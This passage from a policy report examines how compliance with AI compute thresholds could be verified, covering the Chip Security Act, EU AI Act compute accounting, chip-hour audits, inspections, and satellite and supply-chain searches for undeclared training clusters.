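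The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to act and a choice of mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and timed location signals. The law's strength would depend heavily on this choice, because an attestation is only a company's declaration, which still has to be tested by an inspection or a location signal.

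Supporters and the industry disagree about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks after Foster's remarks appeared. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers, but gives little evidence about whether the tool would work against a customer determined to fool it.

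Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text provides for "periodic" audits when it should require random or short-notice ones. Rehman, a blogger, admits having no legal experience, but the point is sound. New START inspectors came at short notice and chose which missile to examine only after arriving. The sampling calculation above also fails if the host knows the date and can prepare. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them by regulation.

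An early draft from July 2025, on the House Rules Committee website, argued that tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. That would help export controls, but the Act would be less useful for a treaty because it covers only chips that the United States exports. It would not apply to chips in Virginia or those Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

### Adding up a training run

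Knowing how many chips a developer has is only the first step in checking a training threshold. The total also depends on speed, utilisation and time:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer uses 4,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed they would perform 3.08 × 10^25 operations in total. Heim and his co-authors say utilisation is usually 20 to 60 per cent when training language models.

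| Utilisation | Total operations | Above the EU threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 30% | 0.9 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 32.5 per cent. Inspectors could confirm the number of chips and the length of the run and still not know whether it crossed the threshold. Utilisation is also the input they are least able to observe. It falls when chips wait for data from memory or for other chips to finish a step, and only the operator normally measures it.

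The peak speed can cause disputes too, because it has to match the number format used in training. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the same run used 8-bit numbers throughout, its total would be 1.8 × 10^25 operations even at 30 per cent utilisation. When jobs with different formats share the same chips, Heim and his co-authors recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

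A second formula starts from the model and ignores the hardware:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token of text in training, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those are counted. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this method gives a training total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

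Suppose the developer with 4,000 H100s trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which implies a utilisation of about 34 per cent. If the developer had reported 30 per cent, the two totals would differ by 14 per cent but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Which computation the EU counts

The EU's compute total is cumulative, so a developer can't stop counting when the main training run ends. According to Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, the total covers "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment", including the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by other models).

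Heim and his co-authors propose a more exact test. They would count computation that directly changes the parameters of the deployed model, plus any computation by other models that is useful only for training that one. They would leave out abandoned experiments because, they argue, these add to a developer's general knowledge rather than to one particular model. The study represents their own views, not the Commission's.

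The test would also exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse that data to train other models. The authors acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111. In the example of 4,000 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, the main run took 0.92 × 10^25 operations. If the developer spent another 0.1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 under the recital and 0.92 × 10^25 under the authors' test. Measuring compute more accurately would not settle which total is right, because the two rules differ on which operations to count.

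Models assembled from other models produce larger differences. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, adding up their training compute gives 10^26. The authors would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25, because combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They concede that this could understate the total and suggest that regulators change the method if developers start to exploit it.

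A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. The paper argues that developers know a model will reach the threshold once they have committed the chips to a run, usually shortly before training starts. It recommends that the notice include the number and type of chips, the planned duration, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. A regulator could then apply both formulas.

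They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the current one would cover too many models for regulators to examine. Their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models exceeding 10^25. At the higher end, the Commission could do little more than check the arithmetic in each notice.

### Checking a declared total

The Joint Research Centre study suggests that regulators require both calculations and compare them. If the results differ by more than a factor of ten, or don't fit other information from the developer, the regulator would have evidence of non-compliance. The electricity used during training could supply a third estimate.

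The tenfold margin is wide because the two formulas can differ by a factor of up to two, even when everyone is honest, if analysts have to guess some of the inputs. For example, a model declared at 0.6 × 10^25 by one method could come out at 1.2 × 10^25 by the other. The comparison is therefore least reliable near the threshold, where the regulator most needs an answer.

Another weakness is that every input comes from the developer. A developer that understated the number of training tokens and the length of the run by the same proportion would pass. The paper accepts that the comparison can't detect a consistent fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

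Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and the companies know how the chips are connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months strongly suggest a large training run. But rental records give only an upper limit on its size. If utilisation is at most 60 per cent, 4,000 H100s could perform up to 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so the records wouldn't show whether a run had reached 10^25.

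Getting those records could be hard. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or have to enforce its law abroad. Cloud companies also owe their customers confidentiality. Their evidence is less independent when the cloud company and the AI developer are parts of the same firm. If a developer rents from several cloud companies, the regulator has to combine their records. The study suggests a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove that they have complied.

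A regulator could also test the finished model. Performance tends to rise with training compute, so a model that does much better than expected from its declared total warrants further investigation. Better data or a better algorithm could explain the result just as well, so a regulator can use the test to choose which models to investigate but not to determine how much compute their training used.

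### Accounting for chip-hours

When the verifier and the operator belong to rival states, the verifier has to consider that the operator's records may be false. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" for this case. The operator records what each chip did, the verifier confirms as much of the record as possible, and both sides calculate whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited run.

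A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A cautious verifier would assume that a hidden run used the chips efficiently, at 60 per cent utilisation. A run of 10^25 operations would then need about 4.7 million chip-hours, or 65 per cent of the total, so the verifier could rule it out after confirming how a little more than a third of the chip-hours were used. A run of 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft treaty would ban training, would need only about 6.5 per cent, so the verifier would have to confirm more than 93 per cent to rule it out.

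The accounts have to cover the longest run that the rule is meant to catch, because unexplained chip-hours accumulate. If 5 per cent of the chip-hours remain unexplained every month, they add up to about 4.4 million over a year, almost enough for a run of 10^25 operations.

One way to check the record is to rerun part of the declared work. Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training. A verifier could choose a stretch between two copies at random, repeat the calculation from the first copy with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the second. The sampling arithmetic for chips also applies here. If the record consists of 100,000 equal stretches and 1 per cent are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of including a false stretch and uses 0.3 per cent of the original computation.

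Reruns don't always match the original results exactly, even when a site has reported its work honestly. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so the verifier has to accept small differences. The two sides would also need to do the reruns on a computer that both trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines reruns with physical measurements. The reruns would confirm that declared jobs are real and how much computation they take. Power meters and other sensors would show whether those jobs account for all the activity in the building. A power reading alone shows that chips are busy, but not what they are calculating. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could use power readings to distinguish training from other work when a state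 is trying to disguise the training. They think the chances improve if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can record the power use of known jobs.

Network traffic is more informative because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. Baker and colleagues propose that devices examined by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.

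Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler approach of limiting the traffic instead of analysing it. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. At one gigabit per second, the group could send out about 30 million four-byte tokens of text every second. But sharing one round of training results for a 70-billion-parameter model, which come to 140 gigabytes, would take almost 19 minutes.

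Such a group could still train a model by itself. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than six years for 10^25 operations but only about seven and a half months for 10^24. The limit therefore works better with a high training threshold than with a low one.

The table brings together the readiness of these methods and the main problem with each, according to the two studies.

| Method | Readiness | Main open problem |
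|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable soon, with precedents | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Limits on outside network links | Small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that need less communication |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could fit existing sites, but suitable devices need design or selection | Working out from power use how much computation took place |
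| Partial reruns | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | Data and code designed to pass the test |
| Network taps | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware | Proving from traffic that only the declared job ran |
| Security features inside chips | Some already common | Trusting the supplier; replacing insecure chips |

The studies differ in tone but broadly agree that most of the technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outline a plausible solution for every problem they identify and think that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. But they say a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although they think engineers could probably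 design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both studies mainly assess proposals. Until hostile testers have tried to defeat working equipment at a large site, a treaty would be safer relying on chip counts, physical access and staff interviews.

### What inspectors would learn

Hosts have a reason to refuse even inspections that work. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

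Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Even seven inspections would not give certainty, and each visit would also let foreign officials look around. An article in War on the Rocks in August 2026 argues that both three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspection.

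The article applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network layouts, utilisation figures and details of the work. The monitor could use these to learn how quickly the other country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites serve the military and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

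The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work the article discusses, have studied this conflict in other fields by comparing missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is easy to see and has one purpose. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspectors who examine it also see the commercial processes around it. A large AI cluster is easy to detect, like a silo, because of its size and electricity use, but it can do many kinds of work, as a fermenter can.

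The usual reply is that inspectors don't need to see everything. Under New START, hosts could cover re-entry vehicles as long as inspectors could count them. A timed signal can reveal a chip's region without showing the building's interior. Heim and his co-authors prefer the hardware-based formula for training totals, partly because developers usually consider utilisation less sensitive than a model's design or dataset size. Baker and colleagues would go further and analyse the data confidentially on devices that both sides have examined together, so that raw records don't reach the other side.

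The War on the Rocks article calls the required property "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the host can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The article treats this as unproven against a rival state. Even a series of short reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. Better AI would make such inferences easier, and analysts could apply it years later to records that seemed harmless when the host released them.

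The reply is convincing for chip counts, where the inspector needs only the number and model of the packages. It is less convincing for training totals close to a threshold. A monthly electricity total reveals little about a laboratory's schedule, but it can't show whether utilisation was 30 or 40 per cent. Readings taken every second might help to determine that, but they would also reveal when each run started, stopped and failed.

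A rule can avoid some of this conflict by asking for detail only where the answer depends on it. Even at 60 per cent utilisation, a site with 1,000 H100s would need about 195 days to perform 10^25 operations. A 90-day run there could not reach that total, so inspectors who have confirmed the number of chips don't need to know anything about the run. For larger sites, the host could keep detailed records under seal and open them only if a coarser check gave inspectors reason to look further. Similarly, under the agreement in the War on the Rocks article, a joint secretariat requests further access when the evidence suggests a violation.

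A host might refuse at that point. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. The other side would then have grounds to act without seeing the secret records, but it still wouldn't know whether the host was hiding a prohibited run or a lawful military project.

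## Searching for undeclared clusters

Inspectors can check every chip on a host's list and still learn nothing about sites the host left off it. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* that unless inspectors can find hidden sites, an agreement "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Two of the eight proposals they compared include no measure for finding such sites.

During the Cold War, each side could search the other's territory for undeclared missile silos because silos are large and take months to dig. A cluster of AI chips can be any size, so whether a search can succeed depends on the size of the smallest cluster that could break the rule. The threshold determines that size.

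### The size a search has to find

For a ban on large training runs, the smallest cluster that matters depends on how long a violator is willing to wait:

chips needed = banned operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

The draft treaty discussed earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes that a violator would use 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation. Under these assumptions, an H100 would perform about 990 trillion operations per second, or 3.1 × 10^22 in a year.

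| Training ban starts at | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 32 |
| 10^25 | 320 |
| 10^26 | 3,200 |
| 10^27 | 32,000 |

The proposed bans span this whole range. Inspectors would have to look for four ordinary servers under the lowest limit, which is the draft treaty's, and for an industrial site that uses as much electricity as a town under the highest. In either case, a violator who could wait two years would need half as many chips.

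### What a cluster looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that few other buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this equipment becomes a weaker sign of a cluster as the cluster gets smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock. It needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so several towers beside such a small building would stand out.

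With 1,000 H100s, the load falls to about 1 MW, and the operator can use air-cooled chillers, the same long metal boxes that sit on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its air-conditioning units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

For each cluster size, the next table adds the number of known data centres at least that large and the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the draft treaty's ban. Koopmanschap and Barten take the data centre counts from a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim.

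| H100s | Power | Cooling | Data centres this large worldwide | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled plant | 335–1,325 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | about 1,325–30,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 | 117 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the range for data centres above 1 MW from the other two ranges; Pilz and Heim did not estimate it. Its lower bound should strictly be 335, since the count above 10 MW could be that low. All the counts are probably too low, because the survey missed many Chinese sites and many data centres that companies run for themselves.

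Inspectors might mistake an even larger number of buildings for clusters. At 10 MW, these include metal smelters, paper mills and many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. At 0.1 MW, they include the premises of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

The last column shows why a low training limit is hard to verify. A cluster just large enough to have distinctive cooling could reach 10^24 operations in little more than a day, and one that looks like a hotel could do so in under two weeks. If the limit were 10^27, the larger cluster would need more than three years to reach it.

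These power figures apply to H100s. If a newer chip did four times as much work per watt, a 10 MW site could hold 40,000 H100-equivalents. Compute thresholds are based on arithmetic, but whether satellites can recognise a cluster depends on how much heat it gives off, so each generation of more efficient chips lets more computing power fit into an inconspicuous building.

### A test on satellite images

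Much of the evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for telling data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample, and the perfect score on them means little without that number. If the classifier found 20 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if it found 100 out of 100. The four misses are also weak evidence that the classifier cannot detect small sites, since one that could find half of them would miss four in a row about once in 16 tries.

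The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms. Inspectors could visit all of them in a cooperative country, but a foreign government relying on satellite images would need another way to narrow the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on this single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

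More seriously, the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The two authors say that researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little, and that hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although hiding the largest would be difficult. Baker and colleagues also expect that inspections and satellite images would have difficulty detecting well-hidden sites whose operators keep strict secrecy. One of the treaty proposals would ban capacity above roughly 10,000 H100s and another above roughly 100,000, so both limits fall within the range where a cluster might stay hidden. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's description of computing power as "detectable" refers to large-scale development, and even there the claim is safer for undisguised sites.

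### Satellites, power records, sales records and informants

A government can use satellites without the other side's permission. Researchers outside government, such as Epoch AI, use them too. Epoch's *Data Centers*, a public catalogue of the largest AI sites, combines high-resolution satellite images with building permits. Epoch generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. A treaty body using the catalogue would therefore have to regroup the buildings under its own definition.

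Epoch concedes that it will miss some obscure sites. It warns, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many data centres below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". 100 MW is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Epoch looks only for the largest sites, but recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than working out which buildings in a country to photograph.

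Power records can reveal an ordinary-looking building that uses a great deal of electricity day and night. Most offices and shops use much less at night. Electricity companies hold these records, so a foreign verifier needs the host's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them. Power lines to very large sites are visible from above. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, in case someone has converted one into a data centre.

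Sales records lead to the owner of the chips rather than to a building. They can be as useful for a small purchase as for a large one, but they no longer show who has the chips once these are resold or smuggled. Baker and colleagues also propose examining the records of suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, which could point to a site even if its chips came from an unknown source.

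Informants can describe what outsiders cannot see, such as what a building is for. According to the draft treaty, even a secret state project would probably involve many people, any of whom might talk. However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

The draft treaty's appendix rates how useful each kind of evidence would be to other countries checking a member's declaration:

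| Evidence | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very | – | – | – |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. The rating for whistleblowers looks too high for the smallest clusters, since one or two people could run 16 chips. Still, the table and *How to Catch a GPU* agree on the main point, which is that a search for a cluster below about 1,000 H100s relies on documents and people because the building doesn't reveal it.

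Other methods help mainly once inspectors suspect a particular site. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Monitoring internet traffic adds little, because chips that train a model together exchange their results inside the building.

Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. If satellites miss half of all hidden sites, power records miss half and informants miss four-fifths, the three together miss only 20 per cent, provided their failures are independent. But a government trying hard to hide a site will probably try to defeat all three at once, and then the failures are not independent.

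### The limit of 16 chips

The draft treaty sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents mainly to fit its limits on training. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The times given earlier in this report, 18 days and five years, are longer because they assume 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

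The authors had two further reasons for choosing this limit. Few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may become quite difficult to find. They call their own limit "likely to be challenging" but allow that it may one day have to fall to eight.

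The treaty text gives each country 120 days to locate and register all its covered clusters, but the appendix allows about two years to find the smallest ones. Under the appendix's schedule, authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A country that followed this schedule could therefore be in breach of the treaty for most of the two years. A staged deadline in the treaty text would remove the conflict. The paper considers one but raises the concern that it would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

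For small clusters, the draft relies on each country to search its own territory, using compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews and police powers. These methods could work against a company that fails to register 50 chips. They are much weaker when the government owns the chips, so the draft also lets other countries gather intelligence and demand inspections of suspect sites.

One objection is that the limit of 16 H100s is lower than necessary. The largest training runs in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations and caused no catastrophe. Running at half their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform that many operations. Even if better algorithms cut the operations needed tenfold, 64 H100s would still take about 50 years, so on this view the limit could be four times as high.

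But the draft is meant to stop training at 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of that figure. At the draft's assumed speed, 64 H100s would reach that total in six months. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much training is dangerous, which satellite images and sales records can't settle. The higher limit wouldn't make clusters visible either, because 64 chips fit in a container as easily as 16 do. It would reduce the number of owners who have to register, which is a good reason to consider it if the higher training limit is safe.

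### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

Because better algorithms reach the same abilities with fewer operations, a regulator who wants to keep covering those abilities has to lower the training threshold. The smallest cluster that matters then shrinks by the same factor:

cluster size after t years = cluster size today ÷ (yearly improvement)^t

The draft treaty uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed fall threefold each year. The research cited at the start of this report equates better algorithms with a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Both figures are averages over past years, so the pace in 2026 may differ.

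Suppose only clusters of 10,000 H100s or more are dangerous today, which is about the size Clymer's classifier could find. The table shows how many H100s could do the same work later.

| Years from now | At 2.5-fold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 640 | 370 |
| 4 | 256 | 123 |
| 5 | 102 | 41 |

At either rate, the cluster would be too small to have distinctive cooling within a year, and it would fit in a container after about five years. Choosing one estimate over the other shifts these times by less than a year.

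Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. After a jump of that size, about 1,400 H100s could do the work that previously took 10,000, before officials could revise the threshold.

This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then in about two and a half years a single H100 could do the work of 16 today. The authors warn that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their hardware limit therefore depends on a research ban, which inspectors would have to verify mostly through interviews, informants and intelligence.

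Undeclared clusters are harder to find when training is spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that breaks a training ban to do so covertly, perhaps by combining several data centres with about 5,000 chips each. A site of that size with H100s would draw about 5 MW, within the range where Clymer's classifier found nothing. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

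### Chips not yet made and chips already sold

Control of production could make up for a weak search because few companies can make AI chips. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft treaty would require tracking each new chip from the factory until it is installed at a declared site, and would stop production wherever tracking proved impossible. According to a nearly identical treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, governments could ban all new AI chips if tracking failed, but they would lose the chips' peaceful uses.

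Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if no new chip can go untracked, countries need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Production control is also less affected by falling thresholds, because a register can track a single chip as closely as a thousand. A secret chip factory would be much larger than the data centres it supplied, and they think nobody could build one for advanced AI chips today. They treat the tracking system as technically sufficient without testing it, and they leave aside legal, commercial and political obstacles. They acknowledge in the draft that China has a growing chip industry, so the system would need Chinese cooperation from the start.

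None of this finds chips that somebody has already bought. The draft responds to the argument that new chips will soon outnumber the old by saying that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 300,000 chips are hidden when the agreement begins, adding monitored chips lowers the hidden share, but the owners of the hidden chips could still use all 300,000.

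The number of chips that would stay hidden is disputed. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Analysts working from public data had traced only 78 per cent of the world's stock to a named company, but two cooperating governments could demand records that companies do not publish.

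Even the optimistic figure leaves a remainder of 1.5 per cent, or about 303,000 H100-equivalents if the stock was 20.2 million at the end of 2025. In one place, these would need a 300 MW site, which satellites should find. Divided into clusters of 1,000, they would fill 303 sites that resemble hotels or supermarkets, and any one of these could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. A single cluster would need more than 30 years to reach 10^27, so under a ban at that level the remainder would matter only if somebody managed to gather or link many of the clusters.

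Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, under the plan, each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing power, whatever equipment monitored the chips afterwards. Each side can check the other's declaration against sales records, but a government that suspects its rival of buying chips secretly may also doubt the rival's records.

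AI chips have a useful life of only a few years, according to the draft, so a secret stock would shrink without new supplies. But if half of it failed within three years while algorithms improved threefold a year, the surviving chips could do the work that would have required 13 times the original stock at the start. Waiting for old chips to fail therefore helps only if the research ban holds.

When tracking begins therefore matters a lot. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did by peak 8-bit speed in the year to mid-2026, starting the register a year late will leave governments with 2.6 times as much existing computing power to track down.
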